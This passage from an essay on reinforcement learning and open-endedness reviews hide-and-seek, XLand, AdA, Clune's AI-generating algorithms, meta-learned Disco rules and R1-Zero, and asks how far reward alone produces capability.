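These organisms had no reward to learn from, but Schmidgall and Hays still decided what fed them and what killed them. In Pong, changing those rules changed the behaviour just as changing a reward would. The difference between survival rules and a reward is even smaller in the pole-balancing task, where a reinforcement learner normally gets one point for each step that the pole stays up, so its total reward equals its lifespan.

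Each population also became good at only one game. Selection worked poorly when luck played a large part, because a good organism had only one life and could fail through bad luck. A population of simulated walkers with some randomness in their movements repeatedly shrank sharply, and sometimes died out, until the researchers let only 10% of the copies mutate.

### Hide-and-seek

Competition can make a simple world harder over time. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents lost points for straying too far from the play area, but nothing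 rewarded them for using the objects. Six strategies emerged, each in response to the one before:

| Games played, in millions | New strategy |
| --- | --- |
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 380 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, and ride the box to the shelter |
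| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

This is good evidence for the claim by Silver and colleagues that a simple reward can produce abilities that aren't rewarded directly. It also fits the idea that rivals matter, since each team's success gave the other a new problem. But the seekers needed about 90 billion steps of experience, at 240 steps per game, to discover how to ride boxes. Baker and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to go beyond these six strategies, because the world allowed only a limited number of them.

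The skills were also hard to reuse. Trained agents were tested on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, they did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or trained to be curious. On a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though they had already built shelters in millions of games.

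### XLand and the adaptive agent

DeepMind tried to get around the limits of a single game by generating a huge number of them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with varying landscapes, objects and players. Each task has a goal made from simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. The player gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true and 0 otherwise.

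Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks failed, so the researchers added several other processes. One selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. Another trained a population of agents and replaced weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. Training ran for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the last. In the first two generations, agents got a reward for achieving a goal and then another for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. Early agents trained without the task selection or this reward scheme learned nothing useful.

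The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. In one test, the agent had to reach a higher floor that had no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up. Stooke and colleagues accept that it may have been following a general habit of disturbing things when stuck, rather than looking for a ramp.

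*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, made learning part of the task. The new version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched, and a third might appear in their place. An agent called AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones. After training, its parameters no longer changed, so it could improve between attempts only by using its memory.

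On 30 new tasks designed by people, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did. It tried combinations of objects, found one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently. This is a small version of what evolution did, because a slow process of reward maximisation produced a fast learner. That process took 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of continuous play, with some early guidance from a smaller agent trained beforehand.

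AdA's ability to learn was still limited to XLand. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another, because such situations were extremely rare in its training. It also depended on automatic task selection, since agents trained on randomly selected tasks did much worse. Reward produced a good learner here, but people had designed both the family of tasks and the method for choosing among them.

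### Clune's proposal

The AI researcher Jeff Clune had predicted this kind of limit. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued that no amount of practice at Go or virtual football will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would search simultaneously for the structure of a learner's neural network, its learning algorithm and the environments it learns in. He called this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it had already worked in evolution. He accepted that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that researchers would have to find a version that needed much less.

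Clune doubted that the search should aim directly at intelligence. Someone who started with bacteria and tried to breed those that did best on IQ tests would fail, because all of them would score zero. A measure of progress can also be misleading. Microwave ovens came from radar research, not from a series of kitchen appliances that heated food a little faster each time. Clune therefore favoured algorithms that keep inventing new problems, in the hope that general intelligence would eventually be the solution to one of them.

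His group's first attempt, an algorithm called POET, begins with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. POET makes altered copies of the course and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current robots. It also tries robots from one course on another, which often let it replace a robot that had stopped improving with a better one. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could not add new kinds of object, such as doors, or create different kinds of task, such as chess.

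Clune suggested that neural networks might generate a much wider range of environments, but he didn't know what reward such a generator should receive. His proposal therefore resembles the branching variety of evolution more than the maximisation of one fixed reward. It also leaves people to decide what makes a new problem worth learning, which is difficult.

### A learning rule discovered by reward

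Researchers have made more progress on searching for learning algorithms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rule that was found using only toy worlds and also worked to some extent in Atari games. Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind published a much stronger result in *Nature*. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of that paper, describes a population of agents that discovered a rule better than many designed by people. Satinder Singh and David Silver, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", were on the team.

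The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, which all the agents share. Discovery repeats four steps:

1. Each agent plays its own game. It outputs a policy and several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards, and produces targets for its policy and predictions.
3. The agent changes its parameters so that its outputs move closer to these targets.
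4. The system works out how to change the meta-network so that agents using it would earn more reward.

The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the fourth step combines two slopes:

∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)].

Here η stands for the meta-network's parameters, θ for an agent's parameters, and J for the reward the agent earns. Suppose the meta-network and the agent have only one parameter each. If raising η by a small amount raises θ by twice as much, and each unit of θ adds 3 to the reward, then each unit of η adds about 2 × 3 = 6 to the reward.

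After discovering the rule, the researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents that start with random parameters. These agents inherit a way of learning but no knowledge of any game. Of the machine experiments so far, this is the closest to natural selection acting as an outer loop that produces a learner, although the method follows a calculated gradient and natural selection does not.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an outside reader's summary, gives the scale and results for the two rules that the team discovered:

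| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worlds used for discovery | 57 Atari games | The same games and two more collections of games |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours | 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours |
| Results in unfamiliar worlds | Third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack | Human-level play in the survival game Crafter |

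On Atari, Disco57 averaged 13.86, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. This beat every published rule designed by people, including the one behind MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on the other tests, so a wider variety of worlds produced a better rule.

The discovered rule differed in part from existing methods. Some of its predictions rose sharply before large rewards, and others contained information about how random the agent's choices would soon become. The rule also used later predictions to set earlier targets, a technique that human designers had found useful but that was not programmed into the rule.

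The team still chose the games and rewards, designed the agents' neural networks, and required some of the predictions to estimate future reward in the ordinary way. They also decided that agents would learn by moving towards targets, and wrote the method for improving the meta-network. In Clune's terms, they automated the search for a learning algorithm but not for the structure of the network or the environments. Discovering Disco103 took at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP, the total if every core had run at full speed. That is a tiny fraction of Cotra's 10⁴¹ for evolution, but the search had much less left to find.

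Two studies from November 2026 tested the approach further. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced the designed games used for discovery with 16 games generated by random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with an untrained rule on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. But DQN, a standard method that DeepMind researchers designed by hand, beat the new rule on 25 of them. DQN also beat Disco103 on four of the six human-designed games. These tests used much smaller agents and less training than the original work, so they don't overturn its results, but they show that the discovered rule isn't best everywhere.

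Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the learning rule Disco103 when an agent's partner is also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the pair's score rose by 1.07. When the researchers put the trained agent back with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent hadn't improved on its own. Disco103 did better in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 and agents trained with a standard method scored 2.99, although the standard method's agents did well with their usual partners. Human intelligence evolved among other learners, so a rule's success in single-player games doesn't establish how well it will work in that setting.

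### Reward after pretraining

The most capable systems trained by reward had already been trained in other ways. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, then trained it by reinforcement learning, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. The model was rewarded for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and for using the required format. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

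During this training, R1-Zero began to write much longer chains of reasoning, check its work and try other approaches when one failed. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these habits. This is strong evidence that a simple reward can add abilities, as Silver and colleagues claimed. But the model solved about one in six of the competition problems before it received any reward, so it often had successful attempts to learn from.

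Like Karpathy's early web agent, a network with random parameters would effectively never receive a reward to learn from. If it chose each token at random from 100,000 possibilities, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be one in 10⁵⁰. Engineers could start with easier problems, as in XLand, but they would then have to design a series of problems that took the network from meaningless symbols to mathematics, as pretraining does.

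Researchers disagree about how much reward adds to what models learn from text. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few attempts. With hundreds of attempts, the original models did as well or better, which suggests that reward had mainly made the trained models more reliable at solving problems the originals could already solve. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Reward can therefore extend a model's abilities, at least with enough training, but both studies started with pretrained models.

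The Anthropic models of 2026 that Kaplan describes also started with human language. Even some work on artificial life now does. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents with no preset objective, but the agents already know a human language when they enter it. Whatever they later invent, they don't have to repeat the part of evolution that produced speakers.

Some of the people who worked on these experiments are now at Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company, which aims to build a system that learns without human text. According to Kahn, Junhyuk Oh will run its reinforcement learning, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, has also joined the company.
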